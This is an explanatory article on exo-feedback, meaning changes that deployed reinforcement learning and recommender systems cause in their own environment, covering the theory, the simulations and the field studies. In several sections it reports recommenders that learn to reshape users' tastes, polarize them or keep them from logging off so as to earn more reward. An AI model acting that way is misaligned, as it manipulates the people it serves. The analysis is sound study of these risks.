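# Exo-feedback: how deployed reinforcement learning systems change their own environment

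## What exo-feedback is and how it differs from other feedback

Exo-feedback, short for exogenous feedback, is a change in the world that a deployed learning system causes but that its designers left out of their formal description of its task. The standard example is a video recommender whose engineers treat the supply of videos as given. People who make videos notice what the recommender promotes and start making more of it. The recommender then chooses from a changed supply, which the engineers' description of the task doesn't account for.

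The term comes from *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a February 2022 white paper by Gilbert, Dean and colleagues for UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Thomas Krendl Gilbert studies the ethics and political economy of AI, Sarah Dean and Nathan Lambert are machine learning researchers, and Tom Zick was at Harvard Law School. They wrote for policymakers and argue from concepts and examples, without reporting an experiment, so their account of how domains respond to learning systems is best read as a set of well-illustrated hypotheses.

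They study reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of machine learning in which a system takes actions in sequence and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. They add that the same loops can arise when a company keeps retraining an ordinary predictive model on fresh data. They describe most social media recommendation in 2022 this way.

### Three loops in a video app

Gilbert and colleagues explain RL through a hypothetical video app. A video starts when the user opens the app. The user can swipe to skip it or watch to the end, after which the next one starts automatically. The system's action is choosing the next video. Its observations are the record of what this user has watched and skipped, and its policy is the rule that turns that record into a choice.

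An engineer could write the policy by hand, using a rule that shows each user recent videos on the topic whose videos they finish most often. But the user may tire of that topic, and would never see videos on other topics they might have liked. With RL, the engineer instead specifies a reward, in this case total watch time, and the system finds a policy by recommending videos and recording how long people watch.

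Formally, the system looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. $H$ is the planning horizon, which sets how far ahead the system counts the consequences of its actions, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a minute of watching ten videos from now counts for about 21 seconds of watching now. The usual mathematics also assumes a state, a summary of the situation complete enough that the state and the chosen action together fix the odds of what comes next. States, observations, actions and rewards make up the specification. The part of the world they describe is the environment, and the wider setting in which the app operates, video makers included, is the domain.

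When a user swipes away two cooking clips and the app switches to football, it is applying the same rule to a new observation, as a thermostat does when the room cools. This is control feedback. Over a week, the system also collects watch times from many users and revises the rule itself, sometimes trying an unfamiliar topic to find out whether people like it. This is behavioral feedback, and a thermostat that learns from past temperatures how early to start the furnace has it too. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), a post on the site of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, distinguishes the two by episodes, meaning single runs of a task: control feedback works within an episode and behavioral feedback across episodes.

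Exo-feedback in a video app begins when video makers respond to their viewing figures. If the app's policy favors attention-grabbing clips, they may turn to outrage and conspiracy, as in the white paper's example, which changes the stock of videos the app can choose from. Smart thermostats could similarly change what people consider a comfortable home, and so change the electric load of whole towns.

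Gilbert and colleagues compare the three types of feedback in a table, simplified below. In RL, an "agent" is the system that acts.

| Type | Channel the information takes | Effect over time | Part of the specification at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control feedback | Between the agent and its environment | The agent reacts | Actions |
| Behavioral feedback | Between trying something new and repeating what has worked | The agent evaluates its policy | Rewards |
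| Exo-feedback | Between the environment and the wider domain | The environment drifts | States and observations |

The last row includes states and observations because the designer's choice of what the system tracks also determines which changes appear to it as unexplained drift.

### Feedback or spillover

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues have defined exo-feedback differently over time, and the wording affects what counts. In the white paper, exo-feedback is a shift in the domain itself in response to the deployed policy. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 follow-up paper, describes it in its 2023 version as feedback "from the target environment to adjacent entities". Lambert's summary for the newsletter Interconnects, *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describes effects on systems outside the predetermined domain.

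The white paper's wording places the change where the system operates, so the system can encounter it later. The other two wordings describe only an outward effect. The difference may be loose phrasing more than a change in definition, since the follow-up paper repeats the white paper's definition a few paragraphs later. Still, an effect that never returns to the system is not feedback in the ordinary engineering sense. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online summary of a chapter in Karl Åström and Richard Murray's control textbook, reserves the word for systems that each influence the other, and if that cycle is broken, the loop is open.

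*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies the same test to automated decisions. A lender's model rates an applicant as risky, so the lender charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This harmful effect of the decision becomes a loop only if the default feeds back into the system, for instance as a record in the data for the next round of training.

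In several published examples of exo-feedback, a system changes its environment in ways that later affect the system itself. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes a news recommender tuned for clicks. Editors respond with clickbait headlines, which the recommender then has to choose among. The paper also gives the hypothetical case of a household that dresses differently because of its smart thermostat, which eventually alters the temperature the thermostat measures. Other examples lack this return effect, or at least need another step to produce it. The white paper mentions carbon emissions and food deserts that might follow when self-driving cars reorganize traffic. Unless those change the traffic in turn, they are spillovers, or what economists call externalities. The follow-up paper classifies Meta's plan to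 release data about its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to outside researchers as a "constructive" form of exogenous feedback, but the release would create a feedback loop only if the researchers' findings shaped later chatbots.

Exo-feedback includes only the changes a system causes in its environment that later affect the system itself. These can show up in the system's own data, as odd inputs or falling watch time, so engineers who monitor that data have some chance of noticing them. Side effects that never return to the system also deserve attention, but they leave no trace in its data, however much damage they do, so someone has to look for them elsewhere.

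### The trouble with "exogenous"

Engineers already used the term "distribution shift" for data that changes after deployment. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish shift that an algorithm causes from shift that would have happened without it. A crash-prediction model trained on summer data will perform poorly on snowy roads, but it did not cause that shift. Exo-feedback is shift that the system causes and that its specification leaves out. The second condition is needed because an RL system is also supposed to cause shift, by moving its environment toward high-reward states.

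The white paper makes this distinction slightly less clear by saying that the shifts could be due to political or economic conditions that interact with the system. A recession that changes everyone's viewing habits is ordinary distribution shift. Exo-feedback is only the part of the change that the deployment causes. Such change is not always bad. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, which makes its own predictions false by preventing the crashes it predicts.

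RL theory offers a worse source of confusion, because much of it uses "exogenous" for nearly the opposite idea. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, split the state into an exogenous part $x$ and an endogenous part $e$, and require that

$$P(e', x' \mid e, x, a) = P(x' \mid x)\,P(e' \mid x, e, a)$$

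where a prime marks the next time step and $a$ is the action. The action does not appear in the first factor on the right, so the system has no influence on $x$. In their example, a controller tunes a mobile phone network while customer demand varies with the news and with traffic accidents. The usage is current: Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, apply it to a small investor whose trades do not move the stock price.

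In this literature, an exogenous variable is one that the system cannot affect. In "exo-feedback", exogenous means outside the specification, and the system does affect the variable. A designer who wrongly assumes that a variable is independent of the system treats it as exogenous in the first sense when it is exogenous only in the second.

A stock-control problem shows what follows from such a mistake. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) treats customer demand as exogenous and the quantity on the shelf as endogenous. If demand unfolds in the same way whatever the system does, developers can test a new policy by replaying stored histories, an advantage that *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) also relies on. Maran and colleagues show that the system can then also learn without deliberate exploration.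 But suppose a policy often lets the shelves run empty and customers drift away to another shop. The policy has then changed demand, which is exo-feedback in a variable labelled exogenous. The stored histories still contain those customers, so replaying them overstates how well the policy will do.

### What each specification leaves out

Whether a change counts as exo-feedback depends on what the designer specified. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy model in which a viewer has an attention span $x$ and an app shows videos of quality $y$. Watch time is $y$ times $x$, and after each video the attention span becomes $0.5x + y$.

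At a steady quality of 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. Suppose the app then halves the quality to 0.5. Watch time drops at once to 1, then falls to 0.75 on the next video and 0.625 on the one after, and levels off at 0.5, because attention shrinks too. An engineer who treats attention as a constant will expect watch time to stay at 1. The further decline is exo-feedback if the designer leaves attention out of the state, but control feedback if the designer includes it, because a system that plans ahead can then take the decline into account.

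Designers leave out a good deal. Dean and colleagues find that most of the simulators in which engineers train recommenders ignore the response of video makers and treat the available content as fixed. The choice of learning method leaves out more, as the white paper's appendix explains:

- In online learning, the system makes a prediction about each new data point, sees the right answer and adjusts. The method assumes that predictions have no effect on which data arrive next, so every reaction by viewers or video makers falls outside it.
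- A contextual bandit, a common tool in targeted advertising, sees some context (say, a user's profile), picks an action and collects a reward. It explores, so it does have behavioral feedback. But it assumes that the next context does not depend on the last action. Boredom that the recommendations themselves bring on is therefore drift.
- Offline RL learns from a fixed batch of past records. It can model how actions change the state, but the system gathers no new experience, and it cannot learn from whatever the policy changes after the records end.

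These omissions are often deliberate. Gilbert and colleagues note that a bandit cannot plan to manipulate people over time, and that offline RL is less prone to reward hacking (collecting reward in a way the designer did not intend). Both approaches leave more drift unmodeled, and engineers tend to correct for it by hand. Recommender teams, for example, add rules for novelty and variety to keep the feed from getting dull. By contrast, performative prediction, the theory of models whose deployment changes the data they are later evaluated on, includes the population's response in its formulation of the problem.

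Another way to include people's responses in training is to model those people as agents too. The white paper pairs each of four design choices with a type of feedback and a risk. It pairs multi-agent training with exo-feedback and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people respond to its use as a target. The reasoning is that if simulated video makers learn and adapt during training, the recommender can learn from their reactions before it is used with real ones. Gilbert and colleagues also warn that learning agents may respond to one another faster than regulators can intervene. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacting to each other briefly produced a trillion-dollar market loss.

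The paper's pairing of exo-feedback with multiple agents is rather loose. Its classic case of Goodhart's law is clickbait, which needs only one click-prediction model and many publishers. The paper also warns that reward hacking can generate exo-feedback, though its table links reward hacking to behavioral feedback alone. In a later post, Lambert and colleagues concede that exo-feedback "does not map as clearly to one type of error".

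### Is it unavoidable?

In the follow-up paper, Gilbert and colleagues call exo-feedback "fundamentally unavoidable in practice" because designers often cannot fit all of a domain's dynamics into a planning horizon and a precise reward function. But a problem that designers often face is not necessarily unavoidable. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more carefully that a system that could predict the dynamics could in principle bring them under control feedback or behavioral feedback, given rich enough observations and a long enough horizon, but that it is unclear whether anyone can meet those conditions.

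Some systems barely affect the outside conditions they respond to. A small investor's trades hardly move the market, and rain falls on a reservoir regardless of how much water the operator releases. Maran and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the reservoir example is not perfectly independent, since the water level can affect evaporation, but they neglect this effect because it is tiny in a steep-sided reservoir fed by large rivers. So an effect that is strictly unavoidable may still be too small to matter. Even according to the white paper, RL could run a power grid without reshaping its environment, as long as everyone agrees what the grid is for and whom it serves.

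The definition also does not imply that exo-feedback is difficult for a designer to predict, although Lambert and colleagues say that it is "by definition". A designer may foresee clickbait but leave it out of the model because modeling thousands of publishers is too much work.

A narrower claim still holds. When a system is large enough to matter to people who can see what it rewards and change what they do, its designers should expect some response they did not specify. This applies to the big recommender systems, and probably to any fleet of self-driving cars that comes to dominate a city's roads.

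### The horizon dilemma

Suppose a designer accepts this and wants the app to anticipate how people will respond. Tastes and production habits change over weeks, so the app needs a longer planning horizon. Gilbert and colleagues stress that neither a long nor a short horizon is better in itself. A self-driving car that plans too briefly may brake hard at every stop sign, and one that plans too far ahead may crawl along to save fuel, angering the drivers behind it. The choice is more uncomfortable for recommenders, as an example with invented numbers shows.

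Suppose a gardening clip holds a viewer for 4 minutes and leaves the viewer's tastes unchanged. An outrage clip holds the same viewer for 3 minutes the first time, but it gives the viewer a taste for outrage, so each later outrage clip holds them for 5. A system that counts watch time over only the next video picks gardening, for 4 minutes rather than 3. A system that counts the next three videos picks outrage, for 13 minutes rather than 12. Both systems are rewarded for watch time, but the longer horizon lets the second get more of it by changing the viewer's tastes.

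*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) gives a definition that fits this case. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it acts differently from how the same learning process would have taught it to act if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Without that effect, every outrage clip would earn 3 minutes, and the system would keep recommending gardening. The white paper describes a similar possibility in practice. A recommender with a long horizon could learn to detect when users are about to log off and steer them away from doing so, which would make valuable content harder to distinguish from addictive content.

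The obvious defense is to keep the horizon short. Krueger and colleagues confirm that this removes the incentive to shift the user base, since a shift can improve only future performance, but they add that it may still occur by accident. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click can fill a platform with clickbait, and it cannot counter the resulting change because it cannot predict it. A short horizon is also hard to guarantee. Krueger and colleagues set learners to maximize only the present reward, and some still acted to improve later rewards, particularly after the researchers added an outer training loop that selected among learners by their results.

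A designer can reduce the dilemma by changing the reward, because a long horizon does harm only to the extent that the reward poorly reflects what people value. If the app in the example were rewarded for enjoyment, and the viewer did not enjoy being outraged, planning three videos ahead would still favor gardening. But the designer would need a way to measure enjoyment, and Gilbert and colleagues use the enjoyment of a video as their example of something difficult to measure.

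## What mathematical models and simulations show

When a deployed system starts to perform worse, engineers usually retrain it on newer data. But if the system itself changed its environment, the retrained version will change it again, and this cycle may never end. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) worked out conditions under which it does end.

Write $\theta$ for a model's settings and $D(\theta)$ for the data that people produce once the model is in use. Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

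$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is about a data point $Z$. If retraining returns the model already in use, that model is performatively stable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The curvature $\gamma$ (not the discount factor here) measures how firmly the data determine a single best model, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Retraining settles if people react weakly enough compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. Each round leaves at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ of the remaining distance to the point where the model settles, so at a ratio of one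 half, ten rounds leave less than a thousandth of the starting distance.

The paper's simplest model, a coin whose bias shifts with the forecast, can be applied to lending. Suppose that 70% of a lender's risky applicants and 30% of its safe ones would default if forecasts had no effect. Through interest rates, each forecast also pushes the true default rate away from 50%, by a quarter of the gap between the forecast and 50%. The lender forecasts 70% for the risky group, but 75% default. It retrains its model and forecasts 75%, and 76.25% default. With further retraining, the forecast and the default rate both settle at about 76.7%.

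If people react too abruptly to predictions, retraining can fail to settle. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining on the latest data makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. Something similar would happen with a traffic app if every driver avoided any road it marked as busy.

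Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this problem by using no-regret learning, in which a system's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If the operator deploys a model drawn at random from those the learning process has produced, the resulting mixture is approximately stable, however abruptly people react. In the traffic example, an engineer could fit each model to all the data so far instead of only the latest batch. The predictions would then run 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and approach 1/2. Farina and Perdomo say their result explains why common training practices prevent runaway feedback loops, though a stable loop can still produce bad outcomes.

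### Stable but worse

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory to systems that act in sequence. In their framework, deploying a policy $\pi$ produces an environment with its own rewards $r_\pi$ and its own transition probabilities $P_\pi$. Let $V_{\pi}^{\pi'}$ be the total discounted reward that a policy $\pi'$ would earn in the environment that $\pi$ produced. A stable policy $\pi_S$ and an optimal policy $\pi_O$ satisfy

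$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V_{\pi_S}^{\pi'} \qquad\qquad \pi_O \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V_{\pi'}^{\pi'}$$

A performatively stable policy earns more than any alternative would in the environment its own deployment has produced, whereas a performatively optimal policy earns the most when each policy is evaluated in the environment that policy would produce.

The paper's one-state example shows how far apart these can be. Imagine an app with two kinds of clip, documentaries (action $a$) and comedies (action $b$), where some documentaries make the comedies more welcome. If the app shows documentaries with probability $\theta$, a documentary pays $0.5 - 0.2\theta$ and a comedy pays $0.5 + 0.2\theta$. At $\theta = 1/4$, documentaries pay 0.45 and comedies 0.55, for an average of

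$$0.25 \times 0.45 + 0.75 \times 0.55 = 0.525$$

which is the most any mix can earn. An engineer who retrains on this data sees comedies paying more and switches to comedies alone. Now $\theta = 0$, both kinds pay 0.5, and the app earns 0.5. No alternative does better in this environment, so the policy is stable. The app has lost the benefit of variety, and further retraining won't restore it.

Ordinary exploration doesn't help much either. If the app shows documentaries 1% of the time, they yield a reward of 0.498, slightly less than comedies, so showing them looks like a mistake. Yet the average reward over all clips has risen to 0.502. The engineer can see this benefit only by comparing whole policies, each in the environment it produces.

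Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm that compares slightly different policies to estimate which changes increase the total reward, then adjusts the policy accordingly. They prove that it reaches a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time, the first such guarantee. The proof requires that the environment react smoothly to policy changes and that every state be visited often enough. It also requires a bonus for varied choices, large enough to outweigh the environment's reaction, so the resulting policy is optimal for the reward plus the bonus. On a real platform, each comparison would take as long as people need to respond, which could be weeks for video makers.

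Even reaching a stable policy is harder in RL than in prediction. Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the designer penalizes policies for concentrating on a few states and actions, with a penalty weight above

$$\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ measure how sharply rewards and transitions react, and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the denominator multiplies the required penalty by 10,000, and at 0.99 by 100 million. Retraining may well converge under milder conditions. But as a guarantee, this covers a system with a long planning horizon only if its environment hardly reacts, or if the penalty swamps the reward.

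Random mixtures solve the problem for prediction but only part of it for reinforcement learning. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture is locally stable if no small adjustment to its policies would earn more on average in the environments those policies produce. It is globally stable if no other policy would, however different. Mandal proves that a standard learning rule reaches local stability without assuming anything about how the environment reacts.

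To separate local from global stability, Mandal constructs a chain of steps with two actions at each. Suppose there are ten steps, and the same action is safe at every step while the other fails one time in five. The environment chooses which action is safe, picking the arrangement in which the deployed policy does worse. A learner that mixes the actions almost evenly survives about 35% of the time, and no small adjustment helps on average across the two arrangements. Always choosing the same action would guarantee survival in one arrangement and give an 11% chance in the other, or about 55% on average. The near-even mix is therefore locally stable but far from globally stable.

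For global stability, Mandal proves convergence only to within a gap that grows with the range over which transitions can shift. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a range of 0.1, the proven limit on the gap is 90. No policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the guarantee rules nothing out in this case. Mandal also calls the gap unavoidable. The main proof assumes that the learner sees only a few runs, all from policies it has deployed. With 20 actions and the same range, that means about 83 runs. A smaller gap remains even with full information.

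Mandal also assumes that the environment reacts to the policy randomly drawn for each episode. Video makers who check their figures once a month would react to the whole mixture of policies, a case Mandal sets aside.

### When the optimum means changing people

Stable policies can be poor, but the lending example suggests some caution about aiming for optimal ones instead. The stable model correctly forecasts a 76.7% default rate for risky applicants. The performatively optimal model forecasts 90% for them, and 80% default. For safe applicants it forecasts 10%, and 20% default. These forecasts are exaggerated, but the average squared error falls from 0.179 to 0.170, because the exaggeration pushes the two groups' default rates further apart and makes borrowers more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when people react weakly. When people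 react strongly, a model can be optimal because it changes their behavior.

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues were among the researchers who worried that recommenders could change their users. A year later, Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated a news recommender that used Q-learning, a standard RL method. It learned to polarize its simulated users early on because polarized users were easier to satisfy later.

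Later work on performative RL explicitly models a policy's influence on its environment, but mostly treats it as something to allow for or exploit. Chen and Huang call the performatively optimal policy the "desired" one. Their definition counts reward the same way whether the system earned it by serving people better or by making them easier to serve. For recommenders, this is still largely a future concern. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes RL recommenders as mostly experimental and not yet widely deployed.

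A recommender can also shift people's opinions without any incentive to do so. De Pasquale and colleagues give a toy model in which a user's opinion lies between 0 and 1 and moves a fixed fraction of the way toward each item the user sees. The recommender matches content to the user's current opinion without planning ahead, showing content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. If the fraction is a tenth, a user who starts at 0.55 reaches about 0.95 after 20 items, and one who starts at 0.45 falls to about 0.05. Replacing a fifth of the recommendations with random content keeps opinions away from the extremes but reduces engagement. The model assumes that people engage only with what they agree with, though De Pasquale and colleagues point out that they also engage with content that enrages them.

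### The case for learning without end

Despite these results, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that a deployed RL system should never stop learning if it still receives a reward signal and its environment is too complex to learn fully in training. They list four reasons why such an environment keeps changing: the system's own actions, outside events, revised goals and situations that training never covered. A fixed policy's performance declines until someone notices and retrains it, and then the cycle repeats. A system that decides for itself when to update could avoid these declines.

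The main examples are commercial. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers gather data and release a new version every one and a half to two hours. With this method, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders, which has learned while in use since 2021, added more than $30 million a year in revenue.

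These results are good, but they mainly concern drift that the system did not cause. Behdin and colleagues rate self-caused change as only "implicit" in Cursor Tab, and their experiment uses a pendulum whose joint rusts. Lyft is a better example, since each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. But a designer can include drivers' positions in the specification, whereas exo-feedback would be something like drivers changing their hours to suit the matching system. In a footnote, Behdin and colleagues say that performative prediction deserves further study.

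The argument is also limited to reward signals that designers can trust, and it includes click-through rates among them. But if publishers turn to clickbait, a recommender that learns continually from clicks would start promoting it sooner than one that engineers retrain twice a year.

They consider the objection that engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release. They reply that a fixed policy will either degrade or need human intervention, and that both carry risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy. Their argument is reasonable for physical wear, such as a rusting joint. But when the system itself causes the drift, a fixed policy has another advantage, because engineers can measure how people respond to it. If the policy changes every two hours while video makers take weeks to adapt, it is difficult to tell which version they are responding to.

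### Simulated shoppers

Simulations can follow a feedback loop for longer than most experiments on real platforms, and they can include a comparison group that receives no recommendations. Two simulations from the same team appear to support opposite conclusions about diversity.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated 24 months of shopping, starting from the real purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. It tested seven recommenders, which were retrained monthly. For each purchase, a simulated customer either took one of 20 recommended items or chose without the recommender, from a mix of generally popular items, the customer's own past purchases and unfamiliar items. An adoption rate, from 0 to 1, set how often customers followed the recommender.

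The study measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when they are concentrated on a few. Raising adoption from 0 to 1 lowered the average customer's coefficient by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, so individuals spread their purchases more evenly. But collective diversity, measured across all customers' purchases together, fell under most of the recommenders, by up to 28%. The exception was NeuMF, the most accurate recommender, which left collective diversity roughly unchanged.

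In the second study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used 1,021 Amazon customers and added 366 listeners from the music service Last.fm. They ran eight recommenders, again for 24 months. Comparing adoption rates at the end gave broadly similar results, though individual diversity rose slightly on Amazon and sharply on Last.fm. But when they tracked individual diversity over time at each adoption rate, it fell month after month. They concluded that the apparent gain was "illusory".

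The two findings are compatible. If the average coefficient rose from 0.4 to 0.5 among customers who ignore the recommender, and from 0.3 to 0.4 among those who follow it, both groups would become less diverse, but the followers would still be more diverse than the others. Comparing the two groups is more useful for finding out what the recommender did than measuring change over time, so "illusory" is too strong.

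The decline over time may have a cause other than the recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues report it at every adoption rate they simulated, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. The decline at zero must come from the rule for unaided choices, which favors past purchases and popular items, or from the measure. The coefficient appears to cover each customer's whole history, and it can rise as the history grows longer even if habits stay the same. For example, someone who alternates between buying coffee and buying a different new item each time scores 0 after two purchases and 0.41 after twenty.

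### The response someone has to write down

Neither simulation includes the central case of exo-feedback, because sellers cannot react and the stock of products stays fixed, as it does in most of the simulators that Dean and colleagues reviewed. De Pasquale and colleagues include such reactions in a small example with three creators, who tend to quit if they receive less than about 10% of all recommendations. Two groups of 100 users each prefer the first creator, a group of 10 prefers the second, and nobody much likes the third.

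If the platform gives everyone their favorite, the second creator gets under 5% of recommendations and probably leaves. The small group's satisfaction then drops from 0.9 to 0.2. Retraining can't reverse the drop, because the videos the group liked are gone. Guaranteeing every creator a minimum share keeps the second creator but forces the platform to promote the third as well. A guarantee in proportion to how much users value each creator's work avoids that waste.

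The example works because its designers wrote down the rule by which creators quit. A platform that knew this rule could include it in its own specification, and the departures would no longer be exo-feedback. Perdomo and colleagues also had to supply a rule when they tested retraining on real credit records, because the records couldn't show how applicants would respond to a new model. They used a formula for how applicants change details such as their number of open credit lines.

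The general theorems need no such formula, but most of them require a limit on how strongly or abruptly people react, which designers rarely know before deployment. The theorems also tend to assume that the same policy always produces the same environment. That is doubtful for video makers, who may have bought equipment and built an audience around last year's policy. Some later models let the environment adjust gradually, but someone then has to specify how quickly it adjusts. The results that drop the limit guarantee stability, but in the example with documentaries and comedies, the stable policy had lost the benefit of variety.

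## What studies of deployed systems show

Simulations require assumptions about how people respond to a system. Field studies can measure the response directly, but most follow viewers and the recommender's learning, which is behavioral feedback, and leave out content creators. One of the largest examples is a campaign by a Chinese short-video platform, with over 400 million daily users, to encourage people to go to bed.

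Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analyzed the campaign, which ran from April 29 to May 6, 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. When these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to the clips' ranking scores. The bonus ended for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 control users, who could see the clips only through the normal ranking. About 18% of the treated users were shown a clip, compared with 2% of the control group.

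The treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. These averages include the many treated users who never received a reminder. Among those who received a reminder because of the bonus, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93%. After the campaign ended, overall use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Treated users who never opened the app at night could not receive the bonus, and they used the app no more than similar users in the control group.

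### How a reminder could retrain a recommender

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little data that could correct the mistake. The reminders supplied that data. When users responded well to the clips, the recommender updated its estimate of their tastes and kept showing them related content after the bonus ended. Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration". They could not observe the recommender's updates directly, so they inferred them from changes in what it showed people.

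Those changes were widespread. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up a 3.9% larger share of the treated group's recommendations than of the control group's. Anime's share was 2.5% larger, and books' share was 2.4% smaller. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans had been seeing before the experiment.

Luo and colleagues consider several other explanations:

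- The clips may have been persuasive or simply novel. In that case the effect should have faded quickly or stayed with the clips themselves, but it lasted for weeks and spread across many categories.
- The clips may have worked as advertisements that made people want more celebrity content. Treated users should then have become more likely to watch what the app recommended mainly in celebrity-related categories. In fact they became more likely to watch in almost every category, with no significant link to celebrities.
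- The clips may have made people fonder of the platform in general. But treated users did not watch more live streams, which the bonus did not affect.

Some results fit the learning explanation less well. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, much less than games. Luo and colleagues also expected the recommender to learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. Celebrity content's share rose 1.7% for the middle fifth of users and not at all for the most exposed fifth, which is in the expected direction, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

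Habit could explain more of the pattern than Luo and colleagues allow. They argue that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns, whereas the campaign reshaped people's feeds. But the recommender uses the time of day. If a clip kept some people up late and this became a habit, they would see more of whatever the app shows at 3 a.m., perhaps games and anime, even if the recommender had learned nothing about their taste in celebrities. The live-stream result counts somewhat against this, since people who are awake could watch streams too.

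If the recommender learned from viewers' responses, the experiment shows behavioral feedback. If it changed viewers' sleeping habits, and those habits then changed the data it received, that part of the effect would be exo-feedback, assuming its designers had left bedtimes out of the specification. Learning seems more likely to be the main cause, but the experiment does not rule out a contribution from changed sleeping habits.

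### What A/B tests leave out

The two groups in the sleep experiment shared a recommender, so what it learned from treated users could also have changed the control group's feeds. Luo and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds. The same problem affects A/B tests, in which a company tries a change on randomly chosen users before deciding whether to launch it.

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, give a formal account of the problem. They work at Roblox, an online gaming platform. Suppose a company is considering replacing its current policy $\pi_0$ with a new one, $\pi_1$. Let $D(\pi)$ be the mix of users and content that would emerge if everyone received policy $\pi$, and let $Y(\pi)$ be an outcome such as watch time. The company wants to know

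$$\tau^{*} = \mathbb{E}_{D(\pi_1)}[Y(\pi_1)] - \mathbb{E}_{D(\pi_0)}[Y(\pi_0)]$$

A test that gives the new policy to a share $\rho$ of users measures something else:

$$\tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{D_\rho}[Y(\pi_1)] - \mathbb{E}_{D_\rho}[Y(\pi_0)]$$

Here $D_\rho$ is the mix that emerges while both policies run. Zheng and Zhao call the difference $\tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho) - \tau^{*}$ algorithm adaptation bias. If only 1% of users receive the new policy, $D_\rho$ is almost the same as $D(\pi_0)$, so the test evaluates the new policy on content and habits that developed under the old one.

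Zheng and Zhao's main example is a new format for thumbnails, the small images that represent each item in a feed. The company launched it in two phases, to different groups of users. Before each launch, A/B tests found no significant effect on the main metrics, but analyses after each launch found an improvement. Zheng and Zhao suggest two plausible reasons. Creators may have updated their thumbnails to suit the format, which would be exo-feedback. Or content that happened to suit the format may have attracted more engagement, leading the recommender to promote it further, which would be behavioral feedback.

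The example is suggestive, but Zheng and Zhao give no effect sizes and do not separate the two causes. The tests may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit that was already present. In their other examples, changes to ranking algorithms produced small gains in tests and larger ones after launch, which behavioral feedback alone could explain.

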